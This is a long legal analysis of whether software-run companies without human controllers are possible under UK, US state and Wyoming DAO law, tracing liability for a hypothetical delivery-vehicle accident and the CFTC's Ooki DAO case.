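In 2015 Parliament passed a stricter rule, *Companies Act 2006, Section 156A*, which requires every director to be human. Bayern and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the older rule was unlikely to last, but it is still in force. The *Small Business, Enterprise and Employment Act 2015 (Commencement No. 8) Regulations 2024* activated only the government's power to make exceptions to the stricter rule. Companies House, the UK's company registry, updated its *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act* transition plan in August 2026, but the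 plan still gives no date for the restrictions to take effect.

Under the plan, a company will be able to serve as a director only if all its own directors are human and have verified their identities. Overseas companies will not be able to serve at all. This would end LoPucki's outvoting trick in its simple form, because every vote on the board would be cast by a human or by a company whose directors are all human. Software could not be a director under either the present rule or the planned one.

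The limited liability partnership, or LLP, gives a British founder more flexibility. It needs two members, but both can be companies, and it needs no board. Bayern and colleagues suggest that two companies could form an LLP and agree to treat the software's acts as its own. The members would still have to approve the accounts. British companies would each need a human director, so a founder who wanted no humans at all would have to use foreign companies. The government's announcement *Notice served on bogus directors as Companies House changes come into force* left identity checks on an LLP's corporate members for a later date.

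The study also covers a bolder version, in which both members withdraw at the same moment. A member who lets an LLP continue for more than six months with fewer than two members can become personally liable, but here nobody would remain to be liable. No rule automatically closes such an LLP, but it could not file valid accounts, and the registry would eventually strike it off. A creditor could also ask a court to wind it up, even if it was solvent. The cyclist would be such a creditor, so the accident could end the arrangement.

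### Directors for hire

Requiring a company to have a human director does not guarantee that a human controls it. LoPucki describes an industry of nominee directors, who lend their names to companies and do as the client says. Two of them were each listed as a director of more than 4,000 companies. Under one standard contract, the nominee acts only on written instructions and must resign within seven days of being asked. Software with money and an email account could probably hire someone on those terms.

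Nominee directors who simply obey their clients are breaking the law almost everywhere, because directors must do what they believe is best for the company. LoPucki argues that clients control them in practice anyway. Of the foreign laws in the survey that require a human representative, LoPucki thought that only the Swiss and Chinese ones were meant to give that person independent control. India's rule is more typical. An Indian limited liability partnership whose partners are all companies must designate two humans, who make its official filings and are liable for its penalties but are not required to run the business.

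### If a state closed the memberless LLC

If a state made the 90-day rule mandatory, a founder there could form A and B instead, and both would always have a member. If the state also banned loops, the founder could place B in another state. Bayern notes that this would make the arrangement harder to uncover in a lawsuit. LoPucki adds that a limited partnership needs only two partners, and both can be companies that the software controls. In an interview with Cambridge University Press, Bayern said that such structures would be "very hard to prevent" because there are so many jurisdictions and methods.

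Bayern and LoPucki both rely on their reading of statutes, and neither cites a court decision upholding a company of this kind. A judge might be less willing than they are to accept a loop built only to avoid a ban.

A state that wanted to close these routes would have to require a human, because another company can satisfy a rule that only requires a member. Britain's rule on directors does require a human, though a nominee could satisfy it. A company may also be able to avoid such a rule by forming in another country. LoPucki thinks a 1954 treaty between Germany and the United States probably lets a Delaware company do all its business in Germany while remaining under Delaware's company law. If so, the delivery business could operate in Berlin without the human director that a German company would need.

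## Who could be made to answer for a memberless LLC

Suppose the parcel-delivery business is a memberless LLC when its vehicle hits the cyclist. Three years earlier, the founder transferred the vehicles and software to the company and withdrew. The company owes the cyclist $400,000 but has only $60,000 in assets, which the cyclist can take. To collect the other $340,000, the cyclist has to find a human and prove that this person owes it. Company law and banking rules require some people to give their names, but giving their names doesn't make them liable for the company's debts.

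### The founder

In a 2014 essay, Bayern imagines a similar accident, in which a delivery drone run by autonomous software hits a car and injures someone. Bayern argues that the system's designer could be liable for negligence for setting an unreasonably dangerous system in motion. The argument first covers software that operates without a company, but Bayern adds that the designer's liability "probably stands" even if the designer sets up an LLC, because an LLC does not excuse anyone from their own wrongs.

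The cyclist would have to prove that the founder was careless and that this caused the crash. If the founder had watched the vehicles fail to stop for bicycles in tests and launched the business anyway, the cyclist would have a strong claim, and the founder's later withdrawal would be no defense. A founder who tested the software thoroughly and left money for maintenance would be much harder to sue successfully. In that case the cyclist could fail to recover the $340,000 despite having done nothing wrong.

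The founder could also say that nobody could have foreseen the crash, because the software may have bought different vehicles and installed updates in the three years after the withdrawal. The cyclist could reply that the founder was careless to leave a fleet on the road with nobody able to correct it. This reply would be especially strong if the operating agreement tied the company to one version of the software and provided no way to replace it.

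Bayern notes that selfish developers may have little reason to form an LLC if they would still be personally liable. To encourage them to register, Bayern suggests that future LLC laws could treat harm done by software as the company's wrong rather than the developer's. Victims would then have a company with an address to sue. But the cyclist would lose the claim against the founder and be left with only the $60,000, so this looks like a bad deal for accident victims unless the law also required such companies to carry insurance.

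### Developers, hosts and mechanics

The founder may have bought the software that runs the LLC from someone else. The software's developer could be liable for careless design, and may have more money than the founder. Makers of defective products can also be liable without proof of carelessness, though American courts disagree about whether software on its own is a product.

Bayern would extend negligence liability to people who keep a physically dangerous system running. A mechanic who repaired the vehicle's brakes badly is an easy case. The cyclist's claim would be much weaker against a cloud company that rents computers to thousands of customers and knows nothing about this one. It would be stronger if somebody had told the company about earlier crashes and it had kept the software running.

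Other contributors are probably too remote to be liable. Bayern thinks the volunteers who maintain Bitcoin's software would probably not be liable for harm done by a program that uses bitcoin, partly because the harm might have happened without any one volunteer's work. The same reasoning would probably protect the author of a general-purpose code library included in the delivery software.

Agency law, which treats a program as its user's instrument, doesn't fill the gap. The founder was the user while running the business personally, but after the withdrawal the user is the company, which has only $60,000.

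### Blaming the software

In California, these defendants may not defend themselves by arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which came from AB 316 and took effect on January 1, 2026, bars that defense for defendants who "developed, modified, or used" the AI.

The California legislature acted even though the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), had found no defendant who had won with the argument. The analysis's main example was Air Canada, whose chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and made the airline pay about 812 Canadian dollars.

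TechNet, a technology trade group, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. They feared courts would read it as excluding any evidence about the AI, including evidence on causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. A later analysis by the California Legislature, *AB 316* (2025), records that the September 2, 2025 amendments clarified which defenses and evidence remained available. The final text expressly allows evidence on all three.

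AB 316 therefore helps the cyclist only modestly. The cyclist must still prove every element of the claim, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee emphasized. The founder could also blame the delivery company, which, unlike Air Canada's chatbot, is a separate legal entity. The statute lets a defendant present evidence about the fault of "any other person or entity", so the founder could argue that the company caused the crash by neglecting its vehicles. A judge might see this as in substance the defense that AB 316 forbids, but the text doesn't settle the point.

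If the founder's argument succeeded, much of the cyclist's damages could go unpaid. Suppose the case were in a state where each defendant pays only its own share, and a jury put 30% of the fault on the founder and 70% on the company. The founder would owe $120,000. The company would owe $280,000 but could pay only $60,000, leaving the cyclist $220,000 short.

### Veil piercing and former members

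Veil piercing is an awkward remedy here, because it moves a debt from a company to its owner, and this company has no owner.

Some American courts have pierced the veil to reach people who controlled a company without formally owning it. A court could use the same approach against a founder who only pretended to leave and, for example, kept the passwords to the company's accounts and paid personal bills from them. If the founder really did leave, only the software controls the company, and it has no money apart from the company's.

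A former member is not liable for the company's debts just for having been a member, since even current members are not liable on that basis. But the founder can still be liable for their own negligence after leaving, and might also have to return money taken out of the company. Under the model LLC act, a member who knowingly accepts an improper payout that leaves the company unable to pay its debts must give back the excess. Claims must be brought within two years, so it would now be too late to bring one over a payout made when the founder withdrew.

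Fraudulent transfer laws often allow more time to sue. The cyclist would generally have to show that the founder meant to cheat creditors, or that the company got too little for what it transferred and had too little left to run on. A founder who contributed the vehicles and never took anything from the company would have nothing to give back.

### Serving papers on software

The cyclist can sue the company without finding any of these people by having the court papers delivered to its registered agent. The agent does not have to pay the judgment. If the agent has disappeared, the model act lets the cyclist serve the papers on the Secretary of State instead.

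In 2014 Bayern proposed adapting this system to software. He regarded the difference between a mailing address and an email address as "just a technical detail". A court could cryptographically sign an electronic message so that the program could check it was genuine. A state that allowed permanent memberless LLCs could require each one, as a condition of staying in business, to maintain a digital address for such messages, pay an annual fee and satisfy any judgment against it.

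AI systems can now read a scanned summons, so the special message format seems less necessary than it did in 2014. But American courts generally don't let a company represent itself, so the software would have to hire a licensed lawyer to defend the case. The lawyer would be one more person the cyclist could find, but would not owe the $340,000.

After winning, the cyclist can have a sheriff seize the vehicles and can get a court order against the company's bank account. If the company keeps its money in bitcoin, Bayern suggests seizing the private keys from the computer that runs the software. The computer's host would have to obey a court order to hand over the keys, even if it had done nothing wrong and owed the cyclist nothing.

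### Bank identity checks

A company can't easily open an ordinary bank account without a human. The Customer Due Diligence Rule, a federal anti-money-laundering regulation, makes banks identify the people behind most companies that open accounts. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which administers the rule, explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2018) that a bank must identify the individuals, "if any", who own at least 25% of the company, and one individual who has managerial control.

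A memberless LLC can satisfy the ownership test, because the words "if any" allow for a company with no large owner. An LLC with 1,000 equal members has none either. FinCEN traces ownership through companies to individuals, so someone who owns 60% of a company that owns half the customer counts as owning 30% of the customer. Two companies that own each other would also have no large owner, because tracing ownership around the loop never leads to an individual.

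The control test is the main obstacle. *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, from the FFIEC, the council of federal bank regulators, describes the person who meets this test as a single individual with significant responsibility to control, manage or direct the company. Software is not an individual, so the delivery company has to name a human.

A memberless LLC might name a nominee as its beneficial owner. FinCEN lets a bank rely on what the company's representative says about its beneficial owners, unless the bank knows of facts that reasonably cast doubt on it. The bank must verify the named person's identity, but it can accept a photocopy of a driver's license, which doesn't show whether that person controls the company. A bank that suspects evasion should consider refusing the account, closing it or reporting the customer.

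The founder could also open the account while still the sole member, answer every question truthfully and leave the LLC afterwards. Banks used to have to identify a company's owners, or have the customer reconfirm the earlier details, each time the company opened another account. FinCEN relaxed this requirement in February 2026. Banks may now limit the checks to when a company opens its first account, when they learn facts that cast doubt on the earlier information, and when their own risk procedures require it, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) reports that FinCEN proposed in November to write this relief into the rule itself, with comments due by January 19, 2027.

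The bank's file could therefore list the founder as owner for years after the withdrawal. That could help an investigator find the founder, but it would not make the founder liable to the cyclist.

Software can avoid banks by using cryptocurrency, but regulators are extending identity checks there too. In June 2026, FinCEN and the bank regulators proposed requiring issuers of payment stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value, to maintain customer identification programs (FinCEN, 2026). Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre, two researchers who oppose AI-run companies, suggest using international anti-money-laundering standards to cut such companies off from banks. *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the two have not worked out how to stop people from taking money to act as the accountable human.

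### Tax filings

The delivery company also needs a federal tax number. The application must name a "responsible party", who has to be an individual unless the applicant is a government body. The founder can fill in the form before leaving, but the company is supposed to report any later change of responsible party, and would then have to name another human.

The default federal tax categories don't fit a memberless LLC well, because they are for LLCs with owners. Federal rules normally disregard an LLC with one owner, so its income goes on the owner's return, and treat an LLC with two or more as a partnership. The founder could avoid the problem by having the LLC elect to be taxed as a corporation.

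If the company has employees, the human who can be found may also have to pay, because anyone responsible for sending the government the taxes withheld from employees' wages can become personally liable for willfully failing to do so. That money would go to the government rather than to the cyclist.

### Reporting owners to the Treasury

Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021 to give the government a record of who owns and controls companies. The reporting rule took effect in January 2024 and covered about 32 million companies (Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues, *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*, 2026). FinCEN's proposed rule (2021) defined a beneficial owner as an individual who exercised substantial control over the company or owned or controlled at least 25% of it.

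A memberless LLC run by software might have had nobody to report under that definition. But companies formed after the rule took effect also had to name their "company applicants", meaning the person who filed the formation papers and, if someone else directed the filing, that person too. A founder who formed the delivery company in 2024 would have been recorded as an applicant, and withdrawing would not have changed that.

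The Treasury stopped enforcing the act against domestic companies in March 2025, exempted them later that month, and made the exemption permanent in August 2026. The exemption left about 20,000 foreign companies subject to the rule. The Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) describes the exemption as cutting red tape for small businesses and announces that FinCEN will delete the information it already holds about Americans. Banks still have to make their own checks.

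Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued over FinCEN's beneficial ownership reporting rule on October 27, 2026. According to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026), they argue that FinCEN had no authority to exempt nearly every company that Congress meant to cover, and they want the court to stop the deletion of ownership data. The Illinois Attorney General puts the share of exempt businesses at 99.9% and expects the data to be gone by February 2027 (*Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule*, 2026). For now, a domestic memberless LLC does not have to file a beneficial ownership report with FinCEN.

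If the states win, the cyclist will gain little directly. The database was mainly a tool for police and tax investigators. It was never open to the public, and an entry in it did not make anyone liable for a company's debts.

### Receivers and dissolution

If the software didn't pay the judgment, the cyclist could ask a court to appoint a receiver, a person who takes control of a company's property and can sell it to pay creditors. The cyclist might also be able to force the company into bankruptcy, where a trustee would do similar work. In either case a human would take over the company from the software. The receiver's or trustee's fees usually come out of the company's assets, so the cyclist might end up with less than $60,000.

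A memberless LLC has no member to ask a court to dissolve it, though the state can still dissolve the company if it misses its filings. Dissolution could take the vehicles off the road, but it would not produce any more money.

A receiver might recover some money for the company's creditors, including the cyclist. If the company bought faulty driving software, it may have its own claim against the developer. The receiver could bring that claim even if the software running the company never did.

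## Wyoming's DAO law and the laws that followed it

In 2021 Wyoming passed a DAO law written with software in mind, unlike the statutes on which Bayern's argument depends. Wyoming had also passed the first American LLC act, in 1977, after a similar proposal failed in Alaska, as the Wyoming Secretary of State (2023) told a legislative committee. Few businesses used the new form until the federal tax authorities accepted it in 1988, but by 1996 every other state had passed an LLC act.

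The Wyoming Legislature's *Wyoming Decentralized Autonomous Organization Supplement* (2021) took effect on July 1, 2021. It treats a DAO as an LLC whose articles of organization (Wyoming's name for the certificate that forms the company) state that it is a DAO. The company must include "DAO", "LAO" or "DAO LLC" in its name and have a registered agent in Wyoming. Ordinary LLC law applies except where the supplement sets a different rule. An existing Wyoming LLC can become a DAO by amending its articles, but a DAO formed elsewhere cannot register.

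### Members or an algorithm

The 2021 act let a founder choose between a member-managed DAO and an algorithmically managed one, in which the smart contract held the power to manage. If the articles did not specify which, the DAO was presumed to be member-managed. The Wyoming Secretary of State's public guide, *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO)* (2021), explained that humans manage a standard LLC, whereas a DAO could be managed by humans "or algorithmically". This exaggerates the difference, since another company can manage a standard LLC, but it shows that officials saw the algorithm as an alternative to human managers.

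Both kinds of DAO had to have "one (1) or more members".

It was less clear what a member of an algorithmically managed DAO would own. The Wyoming Legislature's *Decentralized autonomous organizations* (2021), a working draft of the bill with notes from the legislature's staff, defined a membership interest as a share in a *member-managed* DAO. The staff suggested that the drafting committee consider "whether an entity can have a membership interest in an algorithmically-managed DAO". They also noted that the draft had no rule on how a member would leave such a DAO if the DAO's own documents did not cover this.

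The final act settled neither point. It kept the definition's reference to member-managed DAOs, so an algorithmically managed DAO had to have a member, but the definition gave that member nothing to own.

### What the act required of the code

The articles had to include a publicly available identifier for any smart contract that directly managed or operated the DAO. Under the Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 54, Senate* (2023), this identifier is a public address for the contract, such as a web link or its location on a blockchain. Someone who looks up the company in the state's register can therefore find its code, but won't necessarily learn who wrote it or who can change it.

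Wyoming allowed an algorithmically managed DAO to form only if its smart contracts could be updated. This ruled out the unalterable code that some blockchain developers prefer because users don't have to trust whoever has the power to change it. The rule prevents one of the problems with Bayern's technique, a company stuck permanently with a faulty version of its software. But the act does not require a human to control the updates, and a founder could presumably leave that power to the software too.

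If the company's documents conflict, the articles override the operating agreement, and the smart contract overrides the articles. For example, if a delivery DAO's articles require a member vote before it spends more than $10,000 on a vehicle, but its code buys a $15,000 van without one, the code prevails. The legislature's staff had asked whether this rule would authorize a smart contract to violate the articles. The legislature kept the rule but added exceptions for the company's name, its statement that it is a DAO and the other contents that the act requires. Otherwise, it appears that a smart contract may violate the articles, so a programming mistake could override what the members thought they had agreed.

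A DAO must also amend its articles whenever its smart contracts change. The staff had wondered how this would work in practice. A DAO that changes its contracts every week would have to file an amendment every week.

### Duties and dissolution

Members of a DAO LLC owe no fiduciary duties to the company or to one another unless the articles or operating agreement impose them. They must still act in good faith and deal fairly under the agreement. They also have no right to inspect company records if the information is on an open blockchain. The act requires a conspicuous notice warning that members' rights may differ materially from those in other LLCs.

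These rules suit token holders who don't know one another and may sell the next day, since few of them would expect to owe the others loyalty. But the rules also give a large holder more freedom to vote for a proposal that benefits only that holder.

Under the 2021 act, a DAO dissolved when its fixed term ended, when the members of a member-managed DAO voted for it, or when an event named in its code or documents occurred. The Secretary of State could also dissolve a DAO that no longer had a lawful purpose. More unusually, a DAO dissolved if for one year it had "failed to approve any proposals or take any actions".

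A delivery business acts every day, so the inactivity rule would not dissolve it. But Bayern's fund for computer-checked mathematical proofs would dissolve if nobody submitted a valid proof for a year, unless its code took some other action in that time, such as paying the state's annual fee.

### The 2022 amendments

After eight months, Wyoming stopped requiring DAOs to choose between management by members and management by an algorithm. The Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 16, Senate* (2022) requires a DAO's articles to state how the members will manage it, "including to what extent the management will be conducted algorithmically". According to the Wyoming Legislative Service Office's summary of the act, *Decentralized autonomous organizations-amendments*, the extent to which members or algorithms manage a DAO may now vary.

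Management of a DAO now belongs either to its members or to "the members and any applicable smart contracts", so smart contracts can share control with the members but can no longer have sole control. The legislature also deleted the words that had let a DAO's articles or operating agreement provide otherwise. Every smart contract that a DAO uses must now be updatable.

The amendments also answered some of the staff's earlier questions. A membership interest is now an ownership right in any DAO. If the documents don't specify how people join, anyone who acquires a token that carries a vote or a share of the money becomes a member, and a member who gives up all such tokens stops being one.

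The legislature also added two grounds for dissolution, which took effect on March 9, 2022. A DAO must dissolve if it "is no longer under the control of at least one (1) natural person" or if all its members have withdrawn. Any interested party can ask a court to dissolve it on either ground, and the court must do so if it finds the ground proved. The Wyoming Statutes' *§ 17-31-114* (2026) still requires human control.

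The legislature deliberately guarded against DAOs with no human in control. A staff comment in a January 2022 draft, the Wyoming Legislature's *Decentralized autonomous organizations-amendments* (2022), describes the petition process as a possible trigger "in the event no natural human remained in control of the DAO". That draft would have sent petitions to the Secretary of State, who would have had 90 days to investigate, but the final act sends them to a court.

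### Whether a DAO LLC can do without humans

A Wyoming DAO LLC doesn't need human members, but a human has to control it. The act requires a member but doesn't require that member to be human, and companies can own Wyoming LLCs. In the Wyoming Supreme Court's *Greenhunter Energy, Inc. v. Western Ecosystems Technology, Inc.* (2014), for example, a corporation was the sole member of a Wyoming LLC. A DAO LLC whose only member is another company therefore seems lawful, as long as a human controls the DAO, perhaps by running the parent company.

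Bayern's withdrawal technique almost certainly fails. When the founder of a one-member DAO LLC withdraws, all the members have withdrawn and the company must dissolve, without the 90 days that an ordinary LLC gets.

The founder could argue, as Bayern usually does, that this is only a default rule. The list of mandatory rules in Wyoming's LLC act does not mention the DAO dissolution rules. But under the DAO supplement, a company's articles and code govern its affairs "except as otherwise provided in this chapter". The drafters wrote "unless otherwise provided" where they wanted to let a DAO change a rule, as with fiduciary duties, but they did not write it in the dissolution section. The founder would also have to explain why a legislature that had just made human control a condition of a DAO's existence would let the DAO's own code remove that condition.

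Two DAO LLCs that owned each other would each have a member, but if software ran both, neither would be under human control. Adding more companies to the loop would not change that. Wyoming's requirement of human control is therefore harder to avoid than a rule that only requires a member or only restricts circular ownership.

The rule has its own weakness because the act does not define "control". Suppose 5,000 people hold a DAO's tokens and none of them has more than 1% of the votes. On a strict reading, no natural person controls the DAO and it must dissolve. That would defeat the purpose of a law meant to attract DAOs, so a court would probably accept control by a group of humans. It is harder to predict how a court would treat a DAO in which AI agents cast most of the votes on behalf of people who never looked at them. A founder might also hire a nominee who held the formal power to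 overrule the software but had promised never to use it. If the nominee kept that promise, an outsider would struggle to prove that the software was really in control.

The technique would have had a better chance during the first eight months. The 2021 act gave the smart contract sole power to manage an algorithmically managed DAO and had no rule of its own about the last member leaving. The 90-day rule for ordinary LLCs therefore probably applied, along with Bayern's argument that an agreement could override it. The founder's leftover right to payouts was also less of a problem, because a member who withdrew forfeited all economic rights by default. A judge could still have read "shall have one (1) or more members" as a permanent requirement and not just a condition of forming the company.

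Wyoming's DAO rules apply only to LLCs that choose to be DAOs, so the more obvious route of using an ordinary LLC is also open. *Dissolution and Winding Up*, the part of Wyoming's LLC act on closing a company, contains the usual 90-day rule. Like the model act, the *Wyoming Limited Liability Company Act* leaves that rule off its list of mandatory provisions, and it also binds the company to its operating agreement. Bayern's technique is therefore about as strong in an ordinary Wyoming LLC as in an LLC from any other state that follows the model act.

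| | Ordinary Wyoming LLC | DAO LLC, July 2021 to March 2022 | DAO LLC since March 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can manage | Members or managers | Members or a smart contract | Members, alone or with smart contracts |
| When the last member leaves | Dissolves after 90 days; on Bayern's reading, the agreement can change this | Probably the same | Must dissolve |
| When no human is in control | No specific rule | No specific rule | Must dissolve |

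In *Decentralized Autonomous Organizations and Regulatory Competition*, Blaszczyk reaches a similar conclusion about DAO laws in general. LoPucki had predicted that states would compete for algorithmic companies by offering ever looser rules. Blaszczyk replies that the rules for ordinary LLCs are already so loose that the special DAO forms are "less permissive, not more". Wyoming's 2022 amendments are good evidence for this, but there is reason to doubt how much they achieve, since a founder who wants no human in charge can leave "DAO" out of the company's name and file as an ordinary LLC.

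### How many DAOs registered

There appears to be no official count of DAO LLCs. The Wyoming Secretary of State reported 41,030 new business filings in the first quarter of 2023 but did not count DAOs separately. That March, Cowboy State Daily's *Wyoming’s American CryptoFed DAO Isn’t Worried About SEC Enforcement Action* (2023) referred to "500 or so DAOs" in the state but gave no source for the number. By comparison, Blaszczyk cites a tracking site that counted more than 19,000 DAOs worldwide in October 2023.

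Registration is also a poor measure of use. The law firm Kramer Levin's *The rise and recognition of the DAO* found that Wyoming led the states with special DAO forms in July 2022, but that none of the best-known DAOs had registered there. The paper could not establish how many of the registered companies were active DAOs.

*Wyoming wants to become the Delaware of DAOs with new crypto law* (Schwartz, 2024) reports that the 2021 law had failed to attract DAOs. Miles Jennings, general counsel of the venture capital firm a16z crypto, gave Schwartz two reasons. First, regulators generally treat interests in an LLC as securities, which brings a DAO's tokens under securities law. Second, the Corporate Transparency Act required LLCs to report their owners, which was impossible for a DAO with hundreds of thousands of anonymous holders. The Treasury has since exempted domestic companies from that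 requirement, so the second reason no longer applies to them.

The securities problem remains. In March 2026 a Wyoming judge barred American CryptoFed DAO LLC from issuing its tokens without first registering them as securities, according to the Wyoming Secretary of State's *Secretary of State Applauds Wyoming District Court’s Decision Granting Summary Judgment* (2026). The company has appealed. It argues in a letter asking legislators to change the law, *Regulatory Clarity for Intrastate Token Issuance by Wyoming DAOs and DUNAs* (2026), that no DAO can start operating through smart contracts without issuing tokens. Two human organizers signed the letter and planned to attend the hearing in person, so this DAO at least has people a court or legislature can find.

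### The nonprofit association and other states' laws

American CryptoFed is converting to a newer Wyoming form, the decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association (DUNA). The governor signed the Wyoming Legislature's *Wyoming Decentralized Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Act* (2024), which a16z crypto supported, in March 2024, and it took effect that July. Jennings told Schwartz that a16z crypto planned to make the form a condition of its future investments in DAOs.

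A DUNA needs at least 100 members who have joined for a common nonprofit purpose. It can run a profitable business, but it must use the profits for that purpose and can't pay them out as dividends. It can pay members reasonable compensation for their work. Members are not liable for its debts merely because they are members. Its founding rules can make its blockchain software permanently unchangeable, which Wyoming forbids for a DAO LLC.

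Under the Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 21, Senate* (2026), an association whose membership falls below 100 now automatically becomes an ordinary unincorporated nonprofit association if it qualifies as one, unless its rules specify otherwise. If it doesn't qualify, it can dissolve.

The 100-member minimum makes it much harder for one founder to leave software running an association alone, but it may not guarantee 100 humans. The act defines a member as a "person" with a say in the association's affairs. If "person" includes companies, as it does in LLC law, a founder could form 100 LLCs and have them all join. At the $100 filing fee on the Secretary of State's 2021 list, forming them would cost $10,000, and their annual reports would cost at least $6,000 a year. A court might well decide that 100 LLCs owned by one founder had not joined together by "mutual consent".

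Vermont passed a law on blockchain-based LLCs in 2018, three years before Wyoming's DAO law. The Marshall Islands opened its law on nonprofit entities to DAOs in 2021. Tennessee created its own DAO LLC in 2022, and Kramer Levin found fewer than five registrations there that July.

Utah departed furthest from Wyoming's approach. Nord (2023) explains in *Comparison of Utah, New Hampshire, and Wyoming Decentralized Autonomous Organizations Legislation*, a memo for Wyoming's legislators, that Utah's law treats a DAO that has not registered as a company or nonprofit as the legal equivalent of an LLC. The law, in force since January 2024, adapts a model drafted by the Coalition of Automated Legal Applications. It requires a "disclosed incorporator" but lets the other participants remain private, so someone suing a Utah DAO has at least one name to start with, though being named does not make the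 incorporator liable for the DAO's debts.

### The accident under a DAO LLC

Suppose the parcel-delivery business is a Wyoming DAO LLC. The founder and 200 token holders are its members, and the founder can update the software. As before, the company has $60,000 and owes the injured cyclist $400,000.

As in any LLC, the members do not owe the missing $340,000 merely because they are members. The Wyoming Code's *Liability of members and managers* (2015) applies this rule to debts "arising in contract, tort or otherwise", which includes debts from accidents as well as unpaid bills. The DAO supplement does not require the company to carry insurance or keep a minimum amount of money.

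The cyclist could try to pierce the veil, but Wyoming made this harder in 2016. The state's supreme court had made the corporation in *Greenhunter* pay its LLC's debts, and the Wyoming Legislature's bill summary, *LLC member and manager liability*, confirms that legislators were responding to that decision. Under the Wyoming Statutes (2022), a court may now consider only fraud, inadequate capitalization, failure to observe legally required formalities, and thorough mixing of the members' and the company's assets and business. Fraud is enough by itself, but any of the other factors has to be combined with something else.

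An uninsured fleet backed by $60,000 looks inadequately capitalized, but without fraud the cyclist needs a second factor, which the DAO rules might supply. An ordinary LLC has few formalities to follow, but a DAO LLC has to amend its articles whenever its smart contracts change. If the founder updated the contracts every month and never filed an amendment, the cyclist could argue that the company had ignored a formality required by law. A judge might find the missing paperwork too loosely connected to the crash to matter. The argument would be much stronger against the founder than against token holders who had no part in the filings.

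Even without veil piercing, any member, including the founder, can be liable for their own carelessness. For example, members who voted to install an update after learning that it made the vehicles worse at detecting bicycles could face a negligence claim. The lack of fiduciary duties would not protect them, because those duties are owed to the company and its members, not to people on the road.

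The public identifier could help the cyclist trace payments and read the code that controls the company's money, but it may be less useful for finding out why the van crashed. The statute describes smart contracts as acting on "specified conditions", a phrase that fits an AI driving system poorly. The identifier rule and the rule that contracts must be updatable might therefore not cover the driving software.

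If the founder had been the only member and had withdrawn three years before the crash, the company should have dissolved then. The cyclist could still sue it during winding up and collect the $60,000. If the company had paid out assets after dissolution to people with a right to its payouts, the cyclist could also recover from each of them up to the amount they received. If nobody had received anything, the $340,000 would remain unpaid.

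As an interested party, the cyclist could probably ask a court to dissolve the DAO. In an ordinary Wyoming LLC, only members and, on some grounds, former members can ask for this. If the founder testified in that case that a human had controlled the software all along, the testimony would help the cyclist identify someone to sue for negligence. If the founder testified that nobody had controlled it, the court would have a reason to dissolve the company, but this would not recover any of the missing $340,000.

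## The Ooki DAO case and the liability of unregistered DAOs

Members of a Wyoming DAO LLC have limited liability because it is registered, but many DAOs have never registered anywhere. Three lawsuits in federal courts in California have tested the legal status of unregistered DAOs, and two of them also concern what token holders owe.

### How the bZx founders gave up control

From June 2019 to August 2021, a company called bZeroX LLC ran the bZx Protocol, a trading program on the Ethereum blockchain. Users put up collateral and bet on whether one digital asset would rise or fall against another, according to the *Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2022). The company held "Administrator Keys", which let it change the code, pause trading and control the funds in the smart contracts. Its founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner,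 controlled the company.

A business that offers the public this kind of trading with borrowed money usually has to register with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency that regulates futures markets. It also has to check who its customers are, but bZeroX did neither.

In August 2021 the founders transferred the protocol and its keys to the bZx DAO, which later became the Ooki DAO. The DAO ran the same software and collected fees from users, as the company had, but token holders now decided by vote how the keys were used. A holder would usually raise a proposal on an online forum, test it in a non-binding poll and then put it to a binding vote on the blockchain. Holders voted this way to rename the DAO and to compensate users who had lost money in thefts.

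Kistner explained the purpose of the transfer on a public call, which a federal judge in the Southern District of California later quoted in *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023). He said that other crypto businesses were receiving legal notices and that he wanted this one to be "future-proof". When regulators asked it to comply, he said, there would be "nothing we can really do because we've given it all to the community".

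### The CFTC's theory

On September 22, 2022, the CFTC settled with bZeroX and its two founders for $250,000 and sued the Ooki DAO. *The Distributed Ledger* (2022), a newsletter from the law firm Skadden, points out that the settlement made the founders personally liable both because they had controlled bZeroX and because they were members of the DAO.

The second ground depended on treating the DAO as an unincorporated association, which under federal law is a voluntary group of people, without a charter, who have agreed to pursue a common objective. The CFTC argued that only token holders who had voted were members.

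The Commodity Exchange Act, which the CFTC enforces, applies to any "person" and defines the word to include associations. If the DAO was an association, the CFTC could sue it as a single defendant without proving what each voter had done.

Summer Mersinger, one of the CFTC's five commissioners, dissented. She objected that nothing in the act makes people liable for voting on how a DAO is run, though she did not defend the trading platform. She argued that the agency could have charged the founders with aiding and abetting the violations instead. She also thought that holding voters liable would discourage token holders from taking part in governance.

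This last criticism is persuasive. Under the CFTC's theory, a holder who voted only on the DAO's new name was as much a member as one who voted to keep the trading going. A holder who wanted to stop the violations could not vote against them without becoming a member. Holders were safest if they did nothing, which leaves control to those who worry least about the law.

### Serving papers through a chat box

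Unlike a registered company, the Ooki DAO had no agent to accept court papers. It also had no physical address, so the CFTC sent the papers through the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted a notice on its forum. The chat box was a small pop-up that invited visitors to "Ask us anything, or share your feedback", according to a court filing by the DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group for blockchain-based finance. Soon afterwards, someone posted on the forum about the lawsuit and what to do next. On October 3 the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2022) approved the CFTC's use of the chat box and forum to deliver the papers.

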